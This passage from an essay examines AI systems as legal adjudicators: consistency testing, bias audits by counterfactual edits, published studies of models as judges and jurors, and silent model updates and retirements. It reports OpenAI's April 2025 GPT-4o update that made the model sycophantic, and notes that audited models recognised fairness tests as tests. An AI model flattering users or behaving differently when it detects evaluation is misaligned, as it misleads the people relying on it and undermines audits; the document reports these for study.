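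### Replacing the language model with a classifier

Kieffaber et al. (2025), the developers of an arbitration system called Arbitrus, accept Choi's conclusion that language models are too sensitive to phrasing to judge cases. In *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, they propose replacing them with a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. They put Arbitrus through what they call a "mini-Choi test" and report perfect consistency across all the prompt variants. They also argue that a judge's highest purpose is "amendable consistency", which would make such a test the main measure of whether a system is fit to judge.

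Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus in detail in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, but they have a commercial interest in it. Gandall is chief executive and McLaren chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind the system, which has applied for a patent. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025), the company says Arbitrus can fully replace human arbitrators, deliver a decision within 72 hours and cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000.

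Arbitrus first converts the parties' briefs and evidence into features, which are values that a classifier can process. Several classifiers then each choose one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, the respondent wins, each side wins in part, or the case is dismissed or ends in some other way. The system weights each classifier's vote by its past accuracy and adopts the outcome with the highest probability. Language models search for precedents and write an opinion supporting that outcome only after it has been chosen.

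If a classifier of this kind has a fixed rule, an auditor could replay a case and get the same verdict, or change one feature and leave the others alone. This would restore much of what Kleinberg and colleagues valued in algorithms, provided the company gave outsiders access to the features and the classifiers.

The parties, however, submit prose, and the system has to extract features from it. If two accounts of the same dispute produce different features, even a deterministic classifier can give different verdicts. Fortuna treats its extraction method as proprietary. The system also uses several language models, which Gandall and colleagues say may change with the price of tokens. The classifiers change too, because the company trains later versions on reviewers' grades.

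Perfect consistency is also weak evidence that a model judges well, since the small Llama models that ruled that every policyholder was covered would pass a paraphrase test too.

The opinion also may not explain why the classifiers chose the winner, because the language models write it after that choice is made. In one published example, an executive claimed severance pay and her employer replied that it had dismissed her for misconduct. The opinion ruled for the employer and treated the employer's allegations as enough to find misconduct. An appeal court could criticise that reasoning, but correcting the opinion would leave the classifiers unchanged.

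Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 short disputes that a language model had written. Human graders looked for invented facts or law, unanswered issues, and citations that did not support the ruling. They found only two faults, both in the citations. But the graders did not assess whether the right party had won, so the employer's victory counted as a success. The respondent won 66 of the 100 disputes. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a structural bias, but think it more likely that respondents had the better legal arguments. The test cannot show which explanation is right because it had no correct answers to compare the rulings with.

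### Stable errors and close cases

Voting over repeated runs can give a stable but wrong answer, as it would have for one question in the masked contracts. A tea company had told its supplier that it expected to need an extra truckload of bottles, then refused to take them. The models correctly answered that the company had to pay, and then had to say what price the supplier could charge. The hidden clause let the supplier choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. The models never chose that answer in 84 runs, and in 81 of them they chose the contract price, which appears prominently elsewhere in the document.

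Voting can reduce errors that come from chance, but it makes an error more likely when the model makes it in most runs. If the correct party wins 40% of single runs, taking the majority of 11 runs cuts its chance of winning to 25%.

Close cases are easier to find because their votes differ between runs. An institution could run each case 11 times, issue a verdict only if at least 10 runs agree, and refer the rest to a human. If each run had a 0.95 probability of giving the more likely verdict, the software would decide 90% of such cases. It would decide 70% at a probability of 0.90, 32% at 0.80 and 3% at 0.60. In the 0.90 cases it did decide, it would almost never choose the less likely verdict.

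This rule leaves some chance in the system, because the runs now determine whether the software or a human decides. A case at 0.90 goes to the software 70% of the time and to a human 30% of the time, so a second set of runs would send it the same way only 58% of the time. More runs would make the referral more consistent for most cases, but some will always lie close to whatever threshold the institution picks. The rule also needs people to handle the referrals. Chejarla warns that the system fails silently if nobody staffs the review queue, and in his experiment three in ten items went to that queue.

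A referral rule based on disagreement would not have caught the bottle-price error, since 81 of 84 runs agreed on it. To find such errors, an institution would also need humans to review a random sample of the cases on which all runs agreed, preferably without seeing the software's verdict.

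## Testing for bias by changing one fact

A verdict can be stable and still depend on a party's race. The counterfactual test that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed needs only one pair of runs when the rule is fixed, but with a language model it can take thousands of runs and dozens of versions of the case file. Even then, the test shows more about the system as a whole than about why a particular party lost.

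### Comparing probabilities

For an AI adjudicator, the difference between f(x′), the outcome with the party's race changed, and f(x) becomes a difference between two verdict probabilities:

D = P(x′) − P(x)

Suppose a tenant wins 70% of runs whatever her race, so that D is zero. An auditor who runs each version once will get two different verdicts 42% of the time, and half of those pairs will look like discrimination against her. Telling a real difference from chance takes about n runs of each version, where

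n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

and p and p′ are the two verdict probabilities. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, which is the usual standard.

| Wins as filed | Wins with race changed | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 71% | 32,600 |

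At $2.40 a run, detecting the five-point difference would cost about $6,000, and detecting the one-point difference more than $150,000.

An auditor should test the system at the temperature the court uses. Setting the temperature to zero, where the model allows it, might save money, but Miller (2024) advises against this unless zero is the setting of interest, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models. If the verdict is a single word, temperature zero turns any probability above one half into a certain win. A tenant whose chances were 60% as filed and 70% with her race changed would win both times, and the ten-point effect would disappear. If her chances were 48% and 52%, a four-point effect would look like a change from certain loss to certain win.

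### Why one wording is not enough

The calculation so far assumes a single text of the case, but a party's race might matter a good deal under one description of the dispute and hardly at all under another. The auditor therefore needs m wordings, each in two versions that differ only in race. With n runs of every version, the standard error of the average difference has the same form as the one for an average verdict probability:

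√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings, and σ is the standard deviation that chance alone produces in the difference between one run of each version.

Suppose τ is 0.15 and σ is 0.4. If the auditor runs each version 1,000 times in a single wording, the standard error is 0.15, and an estimated effect of 10 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −19 to +39 points. With 20 runs of each version in each of 50 wordings, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the range narrows to between 5 and 15 points. Detecting a five-point effect with the usual 80% power would take 96 wordings at 20 runs per version, or 71 wordings with unlimited runs.

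The auditor should use the same wording for both versions, changing only the tenant's race. Some wordings help the tenant whatever her race, and this advantage cancels out when the auditor subtracts one version's result from the other's. It would not cancel out if the auditor used one set of wordings for Black tenants and another for White tenants.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe catching an error of this kind in their own work. They tested five current models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases that differed only in the person's name. In one part of the test, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than the other group on a five-point scale, but that sample used different applications for the two groups. With the same applications for both, the difference was 0.01.

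If an auditor runs a few texts many times and treats every run as independent, the results look more precise than they are. Miller found that correcting for related questions about the same passages tripled the standard error on one reading test. An auditor with 1,000 runs of each version in 50 wordings should therefore calculate the standard error from the 50 average differences between versions, one for each wording.

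### What else the edit changes

Any cue to a party's race in a case file also carries other information. A name, for example, can also suggest social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared such cues across 14.8 million prompts. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. An audit that uses only names therefore cannot rule out bias against a witness's dialect.

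Any edit, even a trivial one, might move the verdict a little. An auditor can measure this with a placebo, an edit that changes something trivial. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models for bias against tenants and others who wrote in non-standard dialects of English. As a placebo, the researchers replaced the dialect statement with a trivial preference, such as liking red or liking blue. The dialects had only modestly larger effects than the colours, so without the placebo the whole effect would have looked like prejudice.

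An audit that finds no bias may have been too weak to detect it, so it also needs a test with a known bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data to see whether their method would recover them. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

They also found that showing a model both versions at once is of little use. When candidates in a ranking had identical applications and differed only in race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what the request was for, the models nearly always identified it as a test of fairness. An auditor of an AI adjudicator should submit the two versions separately.

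### Whether one litigant would have won

Suppose a careful audit finds that a tenant wins 60% of runs as filed and 70% with her race changed. She lost her actual case and wants to know whether she would have won if she had been another race.

The two percentages do not determine the answer. It depends on which runs of one version are paired with which runs of the other, and the auditor never observes the same run both ways. The table shows three ways of pairing 100 runs, all consistent with the same audit:

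| Pairing | Loses both | Loses as filed, wins if changed | Wins as filed, loses if changed | Wins both | Losses that become wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 25% |
| Fresh luck | 12 | 28 | 18 | 42 | 70% |
| Opposite luck | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

In every row, the tenant wins 60 of 100 runs as filed and 70 of 100 with her race changed. But the share of her losses that would have been wins if her race were changed ranges from 25% to 100%. More runs would make the two win rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

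This problem does not arise with a fixed scoring function, because it has no random outcomes to pair. It also nearly disappears when the effect is very large. If changing the tenant's race raised her chances of winning from 1% to 99%, at least about 99% of her losses would become wins, however the outcomes were paired.

### Matching runs by their random numbers

One way to choose a pairing is to reuse the random numbers behind the original decision. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Gumbel-max method. At each step, the software draws a separate random number for every token from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This method still selects each token with its original probability.

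Suppose the verdict is one word, "tenant" or "landlord". For the case as filed, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, with logarithms of −0.51 and −0.92. The logarithms differ by 0.41, so the landlord wins only if his random number exceeds the tenant's by more than that. With the tenant's race changed, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the landlord needs a lead of more than 0.85. If the stored random numbers were 0.1 for the tenant and 0.8 for the landlord, his lead was 0.7, so she lost the case as filed but would have won with her race changed. If his number was 1.5 instead, she would have lost either way.

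The Gumbel-max method has a property called counterfactual stability. If the tenant won as filed and the change improves her odds, she is certain to win again. For a one-word verdict with two possible winners, the method therefore always gives the same result as the "same luck" row of the table. A court that adopted it would be accepting the 25% figure, which is the lowest possible and the most favourable to the operator.

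The model's probabilities don't require this choice. Chatzi and colleagues explain that many random mechanisms produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual answers, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the mechanism. They also cite Haugh and Singal's argument that counterfactual stability suits some applications better than others and needs a justification in each. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the token-level method always raises the probability of the token that came up originally. A tenant could reasonably reply that a fair rehearing would use a new random draw, which leads to 70%.

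Anyone with the seed can rerun the software actually in use. But if that rerun settles the matter, the tenant's claim could depend on a programming detail that nobody chose for any legal reason, such as the order in which the sampler lists its tokens.

The pairing also weakens over a long decision. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reused the random numbers. The two stories open the same way, but Lyra ends with nothing while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. In a reasoned judgment, a changed name could alter an early sentence and everything after it. If the new text is even one token longer, each later random number also applies to a different point in the argument. The result would probably move towards the "fresh luck" row, for reasons unrelated to the tenant's race.

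If the operator did not store the random numbers, an auditor with access to the model can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to infer numbers that would have produced the text. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the auditor gets a probability, rather than a yes or no, that the tenant would have won.

Shared random numbers are much less controversial when the question is about the system. The average effect is 10 points in every row of the table, so the choice of pairing cannot bias it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use this fact to compare models. When two models share random numbers, chance tends to raise or lower both scores on the same questions, so the difference between the scores varies less. On standard tests, this cut the number of samples needed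 by up to 75%.

The saving could be larger for a one-word verdict, where distinguishing 70% from 75% would take about 150 matched pairs instead of 1,250 separate runs of each version. The saving would probably be smaller for a long chain of reasoning, because the two texts soon diverge. An outside auditor also needs control over the random numbers, which the large commercial services do not reliably provide.

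### Published audits of models as judges and jurors

Several research groups have changed facts about the parties in legal cases and measured how models respond. None of them both ran the same file many times and tested many wordings of the same dispute.

The largest test concerned criminal sentencing in China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 court judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast online, to produce 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of detail. They asked 16 models to act as a judge and sentence the defendant. For each kind of detail, they estimated the average change in sentence length within the same case.

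With 96 comparisons per model, about ten would be significant at the 10% level by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. Of the 15 models they ran at temperature zero, 14 did. Where the defendant's sex mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently, and where household registration mattered, they tended to give rural defendants longer sentences. Studies of human courts have found both patterns.

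The number of cases makes this good evidence of systematic bias, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out over 1,100 files. The study is less informative about individual cases. On average, more than 15% of files received a different sentence when a detail changed, but some of those sentences might have changed even if the file had stayed the same. Hu and colleagues repeated queries only in a pilot, running each one three times. The main test also used one fixed set of instructions.

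Some of the changed details may be legally relevant. Changing the level of the court revealed some of the most bias, but Hu and colleagues point out that higher courts usually hear more serious cases. A model might treat the court's level as evidence of how serious the crime was, which is a different fault from prejudice against a defendant's sex.

At temperature 1, fewer details had a significant effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness can mask bias. This also follows from the sample-size formula, because more noise makes the same effect harder to detect with the same number of runs. An operator could therefore make a biased adjudicator look fairer by raising its temperature. The models were also inaccurate, with sentences that differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning, so the results are weak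 evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, instead ran a single case many times. They used an eight-page transcript of a mock sexual-assault trial that other researchers had already given to human participants. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the delay before the accusation. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, producing 2,304 responses.

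The models convicted in 21% of runs, compared with 49% for the human participants. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.29 to 1.93. By a rough calculation from the overall rate, the models convicted about 24% of White defendants and 18% of Black ones. The human participants were also harsher on White defendants.

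Running each version 32 times accounts for chance reasonably well, at least when the results are pooled. But the confidence interval applies only to this transcript, and another account of the same trial might have produced a larger effect or none. The instructions may also have affected the verdicts. Before giving a verdict, each model had to answer nine questions, including how worried it was about appearing racist. That question cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier pilot without it also found bias against White defendants.

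Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts at once and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o and o1 showed no racial bias in this test, and Claude mostly refused to choose. In separate runs, the models convicted a higher-status defendant, a dentist, more often than a landscaper, but in the direct comparison o1 picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. A vendor that tested its product only by direct comparison could miss the bias that affects real cases, where the model judges one defendant at a time.

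In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested four models on child custody under Czech law. They described a divorce between Adam and Eve in which one parent had a particular fault, and asked how the children's time should be divided. They then repeated the test with the names "Parent1" and "Parent2". This control is useful because the parents differed in more than sex. Eve had taken parental leave and earned less, and Adam always came first in the text.

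When the fault was repeated violence against the other parent, GPT-5 nano gave Adam an average of 2% of the children's time and Eve 22%. Under the neutral names, the parent in Adam's position got 15% and the one in Eve's position 5%. The names seem to have reversed the difference. But this is one of 36 such comparisons. Each used a single wording and at most 20 runs per parent, and Eve's results varied greatly from run to run. Harašta and colleagues present their findings as exploratory. Depending on the model, 9% to 20% of answers were also unusable, and an audit has to count these failures because a court would have to handle them.

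An edit meant to change one fact can easily change others, as happened in part of a much larger test. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 recent models play jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background differed from their own. However, a model wrote a separate courtroom statement for each defendant, so when jurors saw these statements, defendants with different backgrounds also had different defences. Either difference could have affected the verdict.

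Tests that change one fact can reveal bias that the models' stated reasons omit. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found longer average sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones, but none of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation.

The best evidence on newer models is more encouraging, but it comes from outside law. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The order of the candidates had an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic difference. They ran the models at temperature zero, mostly with reasoning off, and their margins of error do not include variation between runs. A court would need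 to run a similar test on its own kind of case, putting the landlord's statement first in half the files and the tenant's first in the other half.

### What a court could do with the results

In a single appeal, the tenant could prove that her race reduced her chance of winning from 70% to 60%. Whether that is enough depends on what she must legally prove. Suppose she must show that she would probably have won but for her race. The "same luck" pairing puts that probability at 25%, which defeats her claim, while the "fresh luck" pairing puts it at 70%, which supports it. The result would then depend on which statistical convention the court chose.

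It can avoid this choice when the effect is large. If changing the fact raises a party's chance of winning from p to p′, the share of losses that would have been wins is at least

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose a tenant wins 60% of runs on the case as filed and 85% with one fact changed. Then at least 62.5% of her losses would have been wins with that change, however the court pairs the two sets of runs. This minimum exceeds one half whenever her chance of winning with the fact changed is above 80%.

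For smaller effects, a better rule would treat the tenant's reduced chance of winning as the injury. The court could set the decision aside whenever race changed the verdict probability by more than a stated margin, and order a new hearing before a person or a system that does not see the parties' race. The tenant would not have to prove what would have happened in a run that never took place. But she would still need an expensive audit of her own file. Running 50 wordings in two versions, 20 times each, would cost $4,800 in computing, and a lawyer would have to check the 100 texts.

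A challenge to the whole system is easier to prove. The auditor can draw a large sample of real cases, change the race in each and average the differences in outcome, without having to choose a pairing. Suppose the auditor finds that tenants of one race win 3 percentage points less often than they would if they were of another, which amounts to 300 additional losses over 10,000 such cases. A court could stop the institution from using the system or order it to rehear the cases, but it could not identify which 300 tenants would have won.

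That last point can defeat a claim under a rule like the one in *McCleskey*, which requires proof of discrimination in the individual case. California's Racial Justice Act leaves more room for statistical evidence, and *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) describes two routes under the act that rely on it. Whether an audit is enough could therefore depend on the court.

An institution that wants to show its system is fair should have to do more than report no significant difference, since a small enough test will almost never detect one. It could name the largest effect it considers acceptable before the test, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for rankings of job applicants and ruled out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study. Their data on loans and medical triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty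 of that size.

The court should also ask for results by type of case. An adjudicator might favour women in custody disputes and men in commercial ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. But each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm. With 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level, an auditor should expect about two significant results from a system with no bias. The institution and its challengers therefore need to agree on the categories, and on how to correct for their number, before anyone runs the test.

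## Model updates and withdrawn versions

An auditor can run an AI adjudicator thousands of times to test it for bias, but the results apply only to the version tested. The provider of a commercial model can change its weights, its settings and much of its harness without asking the court that relies on it. Providers announce some changes months ahead, but have identified others only after users complained that the answers had got worse.

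### What can change between a decision and its audit

People use commercial models through products or APIs (application programming interfaces). A product such as ChatGPT adds the provider's own instructions and software to the model. An API lets a customer's software send requests directly, with the customer's own instructions. API customers therefore control more of the system, but the provider still runs the servers.

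| What changes | Example | Would a customer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains or withdraws the model | Yes, if it withdraws a dated snapshot; not always, if it updates a model under an undated name |
| Hidden instructions | A new line asks for shorter answers | Only if the provider or vendor announces it |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks a file about an assault | Not necessarily |
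| Search index | A search tool finds a page that did not exist before | No, because the index changes constantly |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save money | Usually not |
| Hardware | Requests go to a different type of chip | Usually not |
| Harness | The default amount of reasoning falls from high to medium | Sometimes |

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI also promises notice, with longer periods for most models. Neither policy covers changes to filters, number formats or chips.

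Arbel and Hoffman point out in *Generative Gap Filling* that a model with internet access may find details about the parties and their dispute. In a replay run a year after an award, the model could find the award itself, and its answer would then match the original because it had read it. An institution can prevent this by saving the passages its search tool first retrieved and supplying them again for the replay.

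### Changes the companies have documented

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from Thursday to Friday. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question on Wednesday, Saturday and Monday morning would have got answers from three different configurations, all called GPT-4o. A judge who asked whether a draft ruling was sound would probably have received more agreement on Saturday than on Wednesday.

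OpenAI admits it did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to the same model in ChatGPT since May 2024. The April version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released it anyway. An institution therefore cannot rely on a provider's successful tests in place of its own, especially for faults the provider did not think to test for.

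Answers can also change while the weights stay the same. In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had deteriorated. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, so the company saw no place where drift could happen. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and servers around the weights degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them:

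- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for several days and of Sonnet 4 for more than a week.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and the faults appeared at different rates on each, which made the complaints hard to connect. Its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September. An auditor who reran a decision from 31 August after the repair would have used the same model snapshot and prompt, so the model's name in the file would not have helped to explain any difference between the two verdicts.

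Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the harness that made the company's coding tool worse in early 2026, while the API was unaffected. First, the company lowered the default reasoning effort and told users so in the product. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later step, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set.

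Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A court whose software vendor made a similar change would have the same trouble, and it would have fewer users to report problems.

### An early measurement and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

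The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common reading of this study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. They pointed out that its first version had tested only prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was working out whether the numbers were prime, and the apparent collapse came from a change in the answer the model usually gave. They also objected that the study had marked code as failing because the newer model had put formatting around it.

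The criticism is right about ability, but an auditor cares about behaviour. If an adjudicator that cannot tell good claims from bad ones switches from favouring tenants to favouring landlords, it is no less competent than before, but it would now decide most of its past cases the other way.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave different answers to a repeated question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a baseline, an auditor can't tell whether a changed answer is due to an update or to chance. The same paper describes a more recent case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

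### Detecting a change from outside

An auditor can look for changes in a model without the provider's help by sending a fixed set of prompts many times, storing the answers, and repeating this later. A two-sample test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the two sets of answers.

Suppose a tenant wins 60 of 100 runs of a close case in March and 40 of 100 in September. The auditor pools the 200 verdicts, shuffles them into two random groups of 100, records the difference in wins between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. Fewer than 1 shuffle in 100 gives a difference of 20 wins or more. If the auditor had chosen a false-alarm rate of 5% beforehand, they would count this as a change.

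Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this idea from verdicts to whole texts. They measure the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If y and y′ are answers from the first sample and v and v′ are answers from the second, the difference between the samples is

average k(y, y′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(y, v)

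The test statistic is zero on average if the model has not changed, and grows when answers resemble others from their own sample more than answers from the other sample. Gao and colleagues tried the test on downloadable models they had altered by storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected the alteration a median of 77.4% of the time.

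In tests of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so an auditor can check only whether the service's answers still match its past ones.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the method much weaker in some conditions. When smaller models ran at reduced precision, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. Detection also becomes difficult when only some requests go to a different model. If the share of such requests is q, the measure above shrinks to q² of its full size. At the 16% that Anthropic's routing fault reached, it would be about 2.6% of its full size.

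A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for the top score. At temperature 0.01, the softmax formula gives each tied token a 50% chance of being chosen. If a small update raises one token's score by 0.02, its chance rises to 88%. The same update would make no visible difference to a token that already led by 0.5, because its chance was practically 100% before and after.

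Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes using border inputs, which are prompts that can produce more than one first token even at the lowest temperature. To find them, they send random prompts three times each at that temperature and keep those whose first token varies. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They later resend these prompts and compare the answers. Detection cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies only on output text. They tried the approach on 131 endpoints. But it needs a low temperature, and current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 do not let users set one, so the method would lose much of its advantage on them.

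Such a test also detects changes that don't affect any verdict, so an auditor of an AI adjudicator should include legal cases in the fixed set, especially close ones. If the verdict is a single word, a small change in the scores shifts a 50% chance of winning about 25 times as much as a 99% chance.

Frequent checks need a lower false-alarm rate per test. An auditor who tests weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, using the token probabilities that some services return. It counted a change only when the measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, and still found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some of them, the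 hosting companies Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

### Snapshots and retirement dates

A dated snapshot protects a customer from deliberate changes to the weights, but only until the provider withdraws it. The schedules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their APIs give these periods:

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Withdrawal | Lifetime | Notice |
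|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

OpenAI's current policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster withdrawal. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so two courts using the same snapshot through different providers may lose access at different times.

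Legal challenges can outlast these periods. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked a federal court in April 2025 to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had ChatGPT write parts of it. The court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds in December, without ruling on the allegation about AI. If an arbitrator had used Opus 4.1 for an award in February 2026, six months after the model's release, an equally long challenge filed immediately would have ended in October, two months after the model was withdrawn. A court that examined the AI's role would presumably take longer.

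Judges who use ChatGPT can lose access to a model sooner than those who use the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, while leaving the API unchanged. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, four months after the date on that model's API snapshot.

Providers also withdraw the tools used with a model. Anthropic dropped the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so an auditor replaying an older model's decision at temperature zero has to use an earlier version of the API. OpenAI planned to close its feature for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, and a court that kept its instructions there needed to copy them before then.

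A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but it is still working out when it can offer continued access. It acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. An auditor could use a retired model to replay an old decision, but only if the provider agreed, and neither company promises to agree.

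### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

An institution can avoid losing access to a model by downloading one whose weights are public, storing the file and running it on its own machines. If it also publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, an auditor can confirm years later that the copy is the same. For exact replay, the institution must also preserve the software and the type of chip.

An institution that runs its own frozen copy of a downloadable model gives up the strongest models, which companies offer only as a service. It also has to secure and maintain the system itself, including repairing any faults in the frozen version. Parties can download the same model, which makes prompt shopping easier.

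Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives much less protection, because the host decides how to run the model even though the public file stays the same. Of the 37 suspected changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 34 affected open-weight models. Gao and colleagues tested only endpoints whose hosts claimed to serve publicly downloadable weights.

### How long an audit stays valid

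An audit applies until somebody changes the model, the instructions, the settings or the harness, so an institution that updates its software every month may have to repeat parts of the audit every month. The institution knows about its own changes and can require its vendors to report theirs. To detect changes the provider doesn't announce, it needs to run regular tests on a fixed set of cases. If these tests find no change, they rule out only changes large enough for them to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews stated its smallest detectable change.

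A new model requires a full audit, because two capable models can decide the same docket very differently, as ChatGPT and Claude did with the cryptocurrency exchange's disputes. If the institution has kept its results for the old model, it needs 1,250 new runs to detect a fall from 75% to 70% in a tenant's chance of winning a given case. Those runs cost about $3,000. The 60 days that Anthropic allows is ample for the computing but may be tight for lawyers who have to check dozens of rewritten case files.

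### Choice-of-model clauses

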